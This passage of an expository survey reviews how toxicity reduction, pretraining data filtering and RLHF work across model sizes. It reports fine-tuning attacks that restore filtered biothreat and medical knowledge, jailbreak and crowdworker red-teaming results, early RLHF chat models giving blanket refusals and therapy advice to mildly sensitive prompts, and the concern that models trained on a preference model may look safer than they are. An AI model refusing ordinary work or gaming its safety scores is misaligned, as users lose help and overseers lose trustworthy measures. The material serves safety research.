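Wang and colleagues tried two ways of training the 530B model further to see whether this would close the gap. Doubling the self-written text to 100,000 documents lowered toxicity probability from 43% to 41% and barely changed perplexity. Training for five epochs instead of three lowered toxicity probability to 39%, but perplexity rose to 9.63 and average accuracy on nine language tasks fell to 58.8%, from 64.6% before any detoxification. The 530B model then had worse perplexity and accuracy than the untreated 8.3B model, and it was still more toxic than the detoxified 126M model. From these results, the paper concludes that larger models take more effort to detoxify.

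The conclusion depends heavily on the smallest and largest models. From 357M to 8.3B, a 23-fold increase in size, the reduction from SGEAT barely changed, at 22, 22 and 21 points. The 530B model was also trained with half the learning rate of the other models, which may explain some of its weaker response. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Very large models often need a lower rate to train stably, so equal rates wouldn't necessarily have been a fairer test, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference is due to size alone. The experiment also included no model between 8.3B and 530B, so we don't know where the decline begins.

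Part of the quality loss at 530B came from changing every parameter. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with adapters, small extra layers that are trained while the original parameters stay fixed. They stopped when toxicity had reached about the level of full fine-tuning and then compared quality. At 1.3B the adapters didn't clearly help, and at 8.3B perplexity after SGEAT was 8.88 with adapters and 8.91 without. At 530B it was 7.22 with adapters and 7.86 without, so they removed about 40% of the increase in perplexity from SGEAT. Task accuracy was also 0.7 points higher, and toxicity probability was 41% instead of 43%. Adapters therefore reduce the quality lost in detoxifying a very large model, but the model remains more toxic than a small one.

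### Prompting and context distillation

In the Anthropic experiment, Askell and colleagues used their seven base models, which ranged from 13M to 52B parameters and were trained on equal amounts of text. They drew 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and sampled 25 continuations of each. They compared three versions of every model: the base model, that model with the prompt of fourteen polite conversations, and a context-distilled model.

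In the plain models, average toxicity rose with every increase in size, for both kinds of prompt. Most continuations scored near zero and a smaller group scored high. The average rose because larger models produced a larger share of high-scoring continuations.

Both treatments lowered toxicity and performed about equally well in the larger models. After toxic prompts, the reduction grew markedly with model size and became large at around 12B parameters. The treated models even seemed to become less toxic as they grew. Askell and colleagues suggest that treatments based on prompting may have stronger effects in larger models and may be harder to evaluate in small ones.

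The comparison has some weaknesses. The plain models received only the first half of a sentence, while the treated models received it inside a dialogue in which the user asked for a non-toxic completion and the assistant agreed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that request, which larger models are also better at following. In addition, all the distilled models learned from the predictions of the prompted 52B model, so the 197M model was imitating a much more capable model while the 52B model was imitating itself.

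Askell and colleagues also found that polite filler can easily distort an automatic toxicity score. The treated models tended to go on to write the user's grateful answer, which lowered measured toxicity more than the treatments themselves did. To get useful measurements, the researchers had to block the models from starting a user's turn.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Different starting levels of toxicity can explain only part of the conflict between the NVIDIA and Anthropic results. If untreated toxicity rises with size, as it did in Anthropic's models, the larger models have more toxicity to remove, and a treatment that brought every model to the same final level would appear to work better on them. But the final levels also followed different patterns. After SGEAT, the largest of the five NVIDIA models was the most toxic, while toxicity in Anthropic's prompted models appeared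 to fall with size.

The choice of classifier probably explains very little. Askell and colleagues used an open-source toxicity detector instead of Perspective API, but the two tools' scores were strongly correlated on the study's prompts (r = 0.829). In NVIDIA's study, average scores from Perspective API and human raters were also strongly correlated across the models tested (r = 0.97).

How the scores are combined matters more. Wang and colleagues report the worst of 25 continuations, while Askell and colleagues report the average of all 25. When Askell and colleagues also calculated worst-case measures, the trends with size became much less smooth. This may be one reason why Wang and colleagues saw no rise in toxicity with size in untreated models. A worst-case measure can hide an increase if it is already near its maximum, as it was after toxic prompts, where 88% to 90% of prompts led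 to at least one toxic continuation. But after non-toxic prompts the figure was only about 50% at every size, so an increase could have shown up there, and the choice of measure can't be the whole reason.

The disagreement about treatment remains whichever measure is used. Askell and colleagues found that treatment reduced toxicity more in larger models, even by the worst-case measures. After toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell in the larger treated models but rose in the smaller ones.

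The methods themselves seem to be the best remaining explanation. A prompt specifies what kind of text to produce and relies on the model's ability to use the context, which improves with size. Fine-tuning on clean documents has to change the probabilities stored in the parameters, and 50,000 documents are very few compared with a pretraining corpus.

Clean documents may also pose a more specific problem, because they contain hardly any examples of a toxic opening followed by a civil continuation. A model that is good at using context could learn to write clean text after clean openings and change little otherwise. The results by type of prompt are compatible with this explanation. In the 530B model, SGEAT lowered toxicity probability from 51% to 32% after non-toxic prompts, but only from 88% to 80% after toxic ones. In the 126M model, the reduction after toxic prompts was larger, from 88%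 to 69%. Neither research group tested this explanation.

Context distillation is a form of fine-tuning, and it worked about as well as prompting in Anthropic's largest models, so it is too simple to say that prompting favors large models and fine-tuning favors small ones. Unlike SGEAT, which trains the model on one correct next token at each position in the text, context distillation trains it on the probabilities that a model already behaving politely assigns to the 50 most likely tokens.

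A third study, *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society* (PALMS), also found fine-tuning more effective in larger models. Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on a small set of hand-written texts that expressed chosen values. They then scored the output for toxicity and asked people how well it matched those values. PALMS aimed at a broader change than low toxicity, so it doesn't directly contradict the NVIDIA figures, but it does make it less likely that large models resist fine-tuning in general.

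"Effort" also means different things in these studies. Wang and colleagues held the number of documents and epochs fixed and measured how far toxicity fell. Their models did not receive equal compute, since one pass through the same text takes roughly 4,200 times as much compute at 530B as at 126M. Askell and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, which requires no training. Neither group measured how much training each size would need to reach the same toxicity level, so neither result yields an effort exponent.

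### Steering one model with another

Methods that change how a model picks tokens during generation can reduce toxicity substantially, but they can also require much more computation. Wang and colleagues applied one such method, DExperts, to their 1.3B model and lowered its expected maximum toxicity to 0.31, compared with 0.43 for SGEAT. However, generation took three times as long, and the model had worse perplexity and task accuracy than the untreated 126M model. Methods such as PPLM, which compute gradients during generation, become impractical at the largest sizes. The 530B model needed 16 GPUs to generate text and 280 to compute gradients.

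Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, introduced a cheaper method, DetoxiGen. It pairs the model that writes, called the generator, with a detoxifier that has learned to produce toxic text. The detoxifier is an ordinary language model with 100 trainable vectors in front of its input, and only those vectors learn from a collection of about 160,000 toxic comments. At every step both models assign probabilities to the next token, and the method combines them as

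P = P_gen + α(P_gen − P_det),

where α sets the strength of the correction. Niu and colleagues used α = 5. Suppose the generator gives an insult a probability of 0.10 and the detoxifier gives it 0.30. The formula yields 0.10 + 5 × (−0.20) = −0.90, which the method raises to zero, so the insult can't appear. A harmless word with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.06 gets 0.10 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.30. The method then rescales all the results to add up to 1. It considers only tokens that the generator already found plausible, which protects the quality of the text.

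Niu and colleagues paired models of different sizes to find out whether one detoxifier could serve a whole family. For the Llama 2 base models, expected maximum toxicity on 1,000 prompts was:

| Generator | No detoxifier | 7B detoxifier | 13B detoxifier | 70B detoxifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.370 | 0.241 | 0.268 | 0.287 |
| 13B | 0.371 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.295 |
| 70B | 0.371 | 0.295 | 0.293 | 0.277 |

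Every pairing of generator and detoxifier reduced toxicity, and each generator did best with a detoxifier of its own size. Wide gaps in size weakened the effect. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the worst pairing was the largest generator with the smallest detoxifier, which had a toxicity score of 0.352. The same generator scored 0.278 with a detoxifier of its own size. Niu and colleagues suggest that two models with the same underlying parameters produce more compatible probabilities.

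They also conclude that larger models make better detoxifiers, based on swapping the roles within a pair. A 7B generator with a 13B detoxifier scored 0.268, and the pair scored 0.285 with the roles reversed. But a swap also changes the generator, so the result could mean that small generators are easier to steer. The rest of the table somewhat supports that explanation, because giving the 7B generator a larger detoxifier made its output more toxic. The differences are also small, and swapping roles between the 13B and 70B models, or between the two largest GPT-2 models, made almost no difference.

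The same-size pairs show more directly how well the method works on larger models. In Llama 2, DetoxiGen lowered expected maximum toxicity by 0.129 at 7B, 0.123 at 13B and 0.094 at 70B. In GPT-2, the four reductions were between 0.230 and 0.247, with no clear trend. As in NVIDIA's results, the effect was weaker on the largest Llama 2 model, and the untreated Llama 2 models were equally toxic. However, Niu and colleagues chose α by testing the 7B model and one GPT-2 model, then used the same value for every model. A value chosen for the 70B model might have reduced its toxicity more.

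### Work since 2025

Recent detoxification papers usually test several models to show that a method works widely, and the size comparison is a by-product. Among them, *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) provides the most information about size. Its method, self-reflective detoxification, uses chat models that can already recognize toxic text fairly well. The model first writes freely and marks the toxic expressions in its own output. The most frequent ones, such as "lazy" and "stupid", go on a list of about 50. The model then continues new prompts, and whenever a listed expression appears, it judges whether the sentence is toxic and, if so, rewrites it. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewritten sentence to the original.

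Zhang and colleagues used 20,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about social groups, and tested on 4,000 others. The share of outputs that Perspective API scored above 0.5 fell in all four models:

| Model | Learning rate | Toxic outputs before | Toxic outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 33.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 37.1% | 13.7% |
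| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 39.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 38.3% | 21.5% |

The smallest model ended up by far the least toxic, which looks like a small-scale version of the NVIDIA result, but the table is poor evidence about the effect of size. The models come from different releases, and the higher a model's learning rate, the lower its final toxicity.

The authors also tried 3,000, 6,000 and 20,000 prompts. More data reduced toxicity, and they report that it helped the larger models most. If this is right, it fits the idea that larger models need more training to detoxify, since a model far from its best result has more to gain from extra data. Wang and colleagues couldn't compare this effect across model sizes, because they gave additional text only to their 530B model.

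The evidence for the claim is thin, however. It comes from comparing one 3B model with three models of 7B and 8B. The learning rates also differed between runs, and the same 20,000 prompts produced 19,333 training pairs from Llama 3.1 8B but only 5,957 from Qwen2.5 7B. The time needed to make the data is easier to relate to model size. Processing 3,000 prompts took 3.0 hours with the 3B model, 6.5 hours with an 8B model and 11.1 hours with a 14B model that the authors did not detoxify.

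In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) tested whether clean text from one model can detoxify others. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (about 1.5B parameters) on hate speech to make a toxic copy, then generated text to which the original model assigned a much higher probability than the toxic copy did. Fine-tuning on this text lowered toxicity in GPT-2 XL and in three larger models, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and Llama 2 7B. The settings that worked for GPT-2 XL also worked for the larger models. A developer may therefore not need a large model to produce the clean text. The three larger models are all about the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would weaken in still larger ones.

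In Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, the treatment acts on the input alone. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a vector of numbers. The method makes small random changes to these vectors, scores the resulting continuations for toxicity, and uses the scores to estimate which direction lowers it. With X for the vectors, Φ(X) for the toxicity of the continuation, U_i for the i-th of n random changes and μ for their scale, the estimate of the direction in which toxicity rises is

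g = (1/n) Σ [(Φ(X + μU_i) − Φ(X)) / μ] U_i.

The method moves X a short distance the opposite way and repeats this, usually fewer than four times. The estimate becomes noisier as the vectors get longer. Larger models generally have longer vectors, so they may need more trial continuations for an equally good estimate. NVIDIA's 126M model has 768 numbers per token, and its 530B model has 20,480. The paper's experiments are too small to show such an effect, since they cover only four models from 774M to 8B parameters, each from a different family.

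The models detoxified in these three papers range from 774M to 8B parameters, and no paper compares three or more sizes of one family. None comes near the hundredfold range of sizes that Canale recommends. DetoxiGen's widest comparison, across four sizes of GPT-2, also falls far short, at roughly twelvefold. Readers can't extend the range by comparing new scores with old ones, because Perspective API changes over time. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore reran every competing method for their comparison. The NVIDIA scores all date from before May 2022.

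## Removing harmful text before training

The models in the previous section had all learned to write toxic text before researchers tried to detoxify them. A developer can instead remove unwanted text from the training data, which leaves less to suppress later. In the most detailed experiment on model size, this filtering became more effective as models grew, even though larger models may learn more from whatever the filter misses. That experiment filtered out text about a field of knowledge, and model size seems to have a different effect when the filtered text is toxic.

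### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models from 61M to 1.8B parameters on educational web text from which they had removed medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show any. They wanted a model that knew as little medicine as possible but kept its knowledge of neighboring subjects, especially biology.

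Most filters accept or reject whole documents, which is imprecise. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Across all documents, 77% contained at least one medical token. A document filter therefore has to discard a lot of harmless text or let many short medical passages through.

The researchers labeled individual tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. They took one built for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had another language model describe each feature, and kept 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded very strongly to it (four standard deviations above average). A token next to a medical one also counted if any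 of these features responded to it at all, and they repeated this step until no more labels changed. This let them label a whole phrase like "insert the catheter", not just its last word.

Running a 9B model over the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so these labels were used to train a 224M classifier. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term.

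They then filtered the text in two ways. With loss masking, the model still sees the medical tokens as context, but its predictions of them don't count toward the training loss. Removal also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder, which leaves gaps in the text but gives the model less chance to learn medicine from context.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford summarize the effect as a compute slowdown. They measure a filtered model's loss on medical text and estimate how much training compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss. If the filtered model used compute C_f and the unfiltered one would have needed C_b, then

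slowdown = C_f / C_b.

At 1.8B parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter and token. The 1.8B model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 36 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × (1.8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10⁹), or about 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Dividing by 7,000 gives 5.6 × 10¹⁶, enough to train a model of about 22M parameters on unfiltered text at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. So after token removal, the 1.8B model predicted medical text about as well as such a 22M model would. For document filtering, the same calculation gives an unfiltered model of about 330M. The smallest model in the main series had 61M parameters, so the figure of 7,000 depends on how the curve behaves below that size and is best treated as an order of magnitude.

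The slowdown grows with size because filtering changes how quickly the loss falls. Suppose that the loss on medical text is bC^(−α) for unfiltered models and aC^(−β) for filtered ones, where C is training compute. Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown = (a/b)^(1/α) · C_f^(1 − β/α).

Rathi and Radford found a smaller exponent for filtered models (β < α), so the slowdown rises as a power of compute. Filtered models still get better at medical text as they grow, but they fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size. The slowdown measures only this gap, not whether a large filtered model is still too capable in absolute terms.

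Loss as a measure also favors loss masking, because masking directly prevents the model from training on medical tokens. The researchers therefore gave the 1.8B models multiple-choice questions from two medical exams, and the filtered models scored near chance. They also asked the models common health questions and had another language model judge the answers. After token filtering, answers were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One filtered model, for example, said that bullying and social media cause botulism.

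### Losses in nearby subjects

Token filtering slightly lowered the 1.8B models' scores on biology questions. Scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects did not noticeably change. The models also followed everyday instructions about as well as before.

Rathi and Radford varied the share of removed tokens from 3% to 50% in 521M-parameter models. Stricter filters suppressed medical knowledge more, but they also made the models worse at everything else. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did. The researchers expect larger models to cope better with strict filtering because they can learn the wanted subjects from less text.

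Two further tests used models of up to 521M parameters. In one, the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels, and even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. In the other, filtering that started 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the beginning.

The sensitivity to errors is a reason for caution about much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses. Their experiment can't rule this out, since its largest model had only 1.8B parameters.

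### Attacks on filtered models

Someone who has a filtered model's weights can try to teach it the missing subject. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their models on medical papers until each caught up with the unfiltered model of the same size. They compared filtering with RMU, which is applied after training. At 1.8B parameters, catching up took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

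Token removal was about nine times as resistant to fine-tuning attacks as document filtering, although their slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 200. The slowdown is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning an attacker would need, because the attacker can train specifically on the missing subject.

The trend with size is also less favorable here. Relative to pretraining compute, larger models needed fewer fine-tuning tokens to catch up, whether their training data had been filtered or they had undergone RMU. The decline was steeper for RMU, so filtering's advantage grew with size even though both methods became weaker by this measure.

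*Deep Ignorance* tested a longer attack on a larger model. O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models with 6.9B parameters on 550 billion tokens. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. Their strict filter removed every training document containing at least two of these terms, 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

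The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text. That is only about 0.06% of the pretraining token count, and each attack took 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data, and they note that the benchmarks and datasets they drew their attack text from cost over $200,000 to make.

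Fine-tuning on harmless text is a more common risk, because companies routinely adapt open models to their own documents. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on Wikipedia text. This didn't bring the dangerous knowledge back in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous topic.

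Filtering did not help when the prompt contained the removed material. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and asked them with and without a paper abstract that contained the answer. With the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. This matters for models that can search the web, although a person who could find the same page might not need the model. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstract, and combining circuit breaking with filtering also improved resistance to several other attacks. No combination of defenses withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

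*Deep Ignorance* can't show how the effects of filtering change with model size. Larger models are generally better at using material in their prompts, so they may well be better at using harmful information supplied there, even if filtering keeps more knowledge out of their parameters.

### Quality filters at high compute

Developers also filter web text for quality, but this filtering seems to become less useful as compute increases. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models from 15M to 7B parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and on filtered versions of those samples. The mildest filter kept about half of the tokens and the strictest about 2%. They often repeated the same sample many times during training, and they measured the loss on three collections of cleaner text.

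With the smallest sample, 670 million tokens, models of 330M parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the raw text than on any of the five filtered versions. The 15M model did better with most of the filters throughout training. With larger samples, it took more training for the raw text to give better results. A 1B model trained on raw text needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample to do better than with one standard filter, three passes through a sample of 2 billion tokens, and ten through one of 10 billion.

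Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl and predict that training on raw text would overtake training on text from that filter at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the compute they cite for the largest pretraining runs. Below that scale, filtering for quality should still help.

This result doesn't contradict the findings on medicine or biology, because the two kinds of filter have different aims. A quality filter is meant to lower the loss on good text, so it fails if it discards pages from which the model could have learned something useful, whereas a safety filter is meant to make the model worse at one subject. Mohri and colleagues didn't measure toxicity or dangerous knowledge, so a model that scored best on their measure could still produce abusive text or explain how to make a weapon.

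The results from Mohri and colleagues bear indirectly on safety filters in two ways. First, if data is scarce, an overly broad filter removes harmless text that a large model could have learned from. Second, when they added documents whose words they had put in random order, the larger models still learned enough from them to improve on normal text. A large model may therefore also learn about a forbidden subject from scattered fragments that a filter misses. This fits Rathi and Radford's warning about very large models, but neither group tested it.

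The paper also offers a simple model, a linear network that learns several tasks with clearly distinct inputs. The tasks interfere with one another if the network is too small, but a large enough network can give each task its own component, so learning junk no longer affects learning the other tasks. This might explain why bad data stops hurting large models, although the large network has still learned the bad data.

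### When toxic training text helps

Removing all toxic text from the training data may even be counterproductive. Li and colleagues trained 1B-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up 0% to 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of detoxifying the models, including activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text.

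Steering worked best on the models whose training data was 10% toxic. The table compares them with models trained only on clean text. Toxicity is measured from 0 to 100 using 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Loss, clean data | Toxicity, 10% toxic data | Loss, 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 2.60 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
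| Prompt asking for respectful text | 31.0 | 2.62 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 2.63 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 2.72 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 2.88 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 2.68 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 2.71 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The strongest evidence comes from DPO, which left the model trained with toxic data less than half as toxic as the clean model, at almost the same loss. The evidence from steering is weaker on these prompts. Medium steering of the model trained with toxic data gave about the same toxicity and loss as strong steering of the clean model, so most of its apparent advantage at a given strength comes with a higher loss. On ToxiGen, which tests statements about social groups, the same comparison showed a much clearer advantage for the model trained with toxic data, with a toxicity score of 8.2 versus 19.8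 for the clean model.

Li and colleagues also tried an automated jailbreak on 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, it succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained with toxic data and 46% against the model trained without it. The difference is only 15 requests, which could easily be chance. Without steering, the jailbreak succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models.

Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to how models store concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions representing them must overlap, and suppressing one concept also disturbs others. In a tiny artificial network, giving a rare concept more training data reduced its overlap with the rest. Simple classifiers also detected toxicity more accurately from the activations of a 1B model trained with 4chan posts than from those of one trained without them, which is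 consistent with this explanation.

The theory gives a reason to think that size matters. With N concepts in M dimensions, the largest overlap can't fall below

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

For the artificial network, with 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, this is 0.43. With 8 dimensions it would be 0.21. Larger models have more dimensions, so if the number of concepts stayed the same, toxicity might overlap less with other concepts even without extra toxic text. But larger models probably also represent more concepts. Li and colleagues tested only one size and say that developers should find the best proportion by experiment, so 10% is not a recommendation for larger models.

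Filtering out medical text had the opposite effect on later training. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8B chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

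One suggested explanation is that a model trained without medical text can recognize medical questions by their unfamiliar words. Toxic writing often uses ordinary words in a hostile way, so a model can't identify it by vocabulary. This would explain why removing toxic text makes detoxification harder, while removing medical text makes refusing medical questions easier. If so, filtered models should also be bad at distinguishing topics within the missing field, and small filtered models did have trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

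O'Brien and colleagues tested fine-tuning attacks on models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful content. These models weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behavior than models trained on unfiltered text.

### Rewriting text and filtering later stages

A developer can also rewrite toxic passages while preserving the rest of their meaning. In *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model finds the toxic parts of each document and replaces them with text of similar meaning. Training GPT-2 XL on the rewritten text lowered its toxicity probability from 0.42 to 0.18 and its expected maximum toxicity from 0.43 to 0.20.

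Shao and colleagues report that rewriting also did better than competing methods on Llama 2 7B, OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B, the same three similar-sized models Lu and colleagues used. Like GPT-2 XL, these models had already trained on unmodified web text, so the results show that rewritten text is good for further training, but not what would happen if a model had never trained on the original passages.

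The largest model with a published before-and-after comparison is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It builds on Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop software exploits in government tests. Moonshot then found that further training was making the new model steadily better at such attacks, and removed cyberattack material before releasing the weights.

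Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the failure rate but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

Filtering may still work in very large models despite this small effect. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed the material from the later stages of training (mid-training and reinforcement learning) and kept general programming tasks. The new model therefore started from a base that could already exploit some software flaws. Filtering that started late also had a much weaker effect in Rathi and Radford's smaller models. Writing exploits is closely related to ordinary programming, so much of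 the skill could have come from data Moonshot wanted to keep.

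## Training with human feedback at several model sizes

Filtering rarely removes everything a developer wants to keep out, so chat models usually go through feedback training as well. In 2022 and 2023, Anthropic published results from applying the same feedback training to models of many sizes. The larger models mostly turned out better, though the evidence is much stronger for some of these gains than for others. Feedback has also made larger models worse in some respects.

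### One recipe from 13M to 52B parameters

Bai and colleagues used seven base models built to the same specifications as Askell and colleagues' models, each about four times the size of the one before. For their main experiments they had about 96,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 44,000 of harmlessness.

A preference model turns such comparisons into scores. If it gives replies A and B the scores r_A and r_B, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

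1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the person prefers A, and a lead of two points to 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximize

r_total = r_PM − λ · D_KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r_PM is the preference model's score and D_KL measures how far the model π has moved from its starting point π₀. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001. Since D_KL typically stayed below 100, the penalty came to less than 0.1 points and hardly restrained the model.

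For much of the training, the score rose in proportion to √D_KL. Bai and colleagues explain that a small change of size δ in the model's output probabilities raises the score in proportion to δ but raises D_KL in proportion to δ². When models of different sizes trained against the same preference model, their lines were roughly parallel. The starting score depended on model size, but a given increase in √D_KL improved small and large models by about the same amount. Crowdworkers also rated RLHF models above context-distilled ones by a roughly constant margin across sizes. Feedback training therefore remained effective in the largest model, whereas NVIDIA's fine-tuning on clean text had partly lost its effect at the largest size.

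The comparison data favored large models. Almost all of it paired replies from 52B models, so the preference models had few examples of the kind of text that small models write. Training was also less stable at small sizes, and the researchers had to cut some runs short.

Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. For example, the most helpful answer to someone planning a robbery is also the most harmful. Preference models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both kinds solved most of this problem, and larger preference models were less sensitive to the proportions of the two. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in the training loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the 13M model but only 1.5% in the 52B model. They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful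 ones.

The conflict also appeared in the chat models. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated answer to anything even slightly sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy when they expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn and scores well on harmful requests. The data was also of little use for teaching better answers, because the crowdworkers who were provoking the model always continued with its more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by increasing the share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

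A few harmful examples, as well as a larger model, can improve the recognition of harmful requests. In a side experiment, the researchers tried to detect such requests from a model's internal activations. Without any harmful examples, the best AUC from any model was about 0.85. With ten examples, the 13M model reached 0.86 and the 52B model 0.94.

### The alignment tax

Bai and colleagues tested every model size before and after RLHF on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion to see whether the training reduced capability. The small models got substantially worse. The 13B and 52B models improved without examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and stayed the same when the prompt included solved examples (few-shot). Bai and colleagues call the improvement an "alignment bonus".

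The difference between the two kinds of prompt suggests that RLHF didn't teach the large models new facts. Solved examples show a model what sort of answer the tester wants, and RLHF seems to have had a similar effect. The programming results are compatible with this. RLHF lowered the scores of small models already fine-tuned on Python code and raised the scores of large ones, but giving the large code model a suitable prompt worked slightly better than RLHF.

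The model size at which training with human feedback stops lowering evaluation scores and starts raising them probably depends on how this experiment was set up. People gave feedback on responses from 52B models, which may have made the feedback less suitable for training small ones, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. They also listed the answer options in multiple-choice questions, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones and can make improvement with size look more sudden than it is.

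Canale notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, lost performance on some public tests, and that OpenAI greatly reduced the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the RLHF. Askell and colleagues found that prompting reduced large models' performance only slightly overall, but that on one text-completion benchmark the reduction didn't depend on model size.

Canale also proposes measuring the tax as the capability a model loses in reaching a fixed level of safety. Bai and colleagues instead trained every model the same way and measured how much capability it lost. If the small models ended up less safe as well as less capable, the comparison understates how much capability they would lose in becoming as safe as the large ones.

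### People attacking models of three sizes

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) tested how well such training works when people try to defeat it. They paid 324 crowdworkers to talk with an assistant and try to make it behave badly. Each worker talked to a randomly assigned model without being told which one. At every turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns.

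There were four versions of the assistant. The plain model had one sample conversation in its prompt, and the prompted model had fourteen, taken from Askell and colleagues. The rejection sampling version generated 16 replies with the prompted model, and a preference model picked the two least harmful to show the worker. The RLHF version was trained to score well on the same preference model. The table gives the number of attacks on each version, for a total of 38,961.

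| Version | 2.7B | 13B | 52B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| RLHF | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

The 52B prompted model drew so many attacks because the researchers used those conversations to train the preference models.

Ganguli and colleagues concluded that RLHF models become harder to attack as they grow, while the other three versions show no trend. This result depends on how they scored success. The workers rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation, and these ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. The RLHF trend appeared only when the researchers used a preference model to score every reply for harmlessness and kept the worst score in each conversation.

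RLHF trains a model to get high scores from a preference model, so a high score afterwards is weak evidence of safety. If larger models are better at earning such scores, they will look safer even when people find them no harder to provoke. Preference model scores did correlate with human ratings of the attacks, but scores varied widely among attacks with the same human rating.

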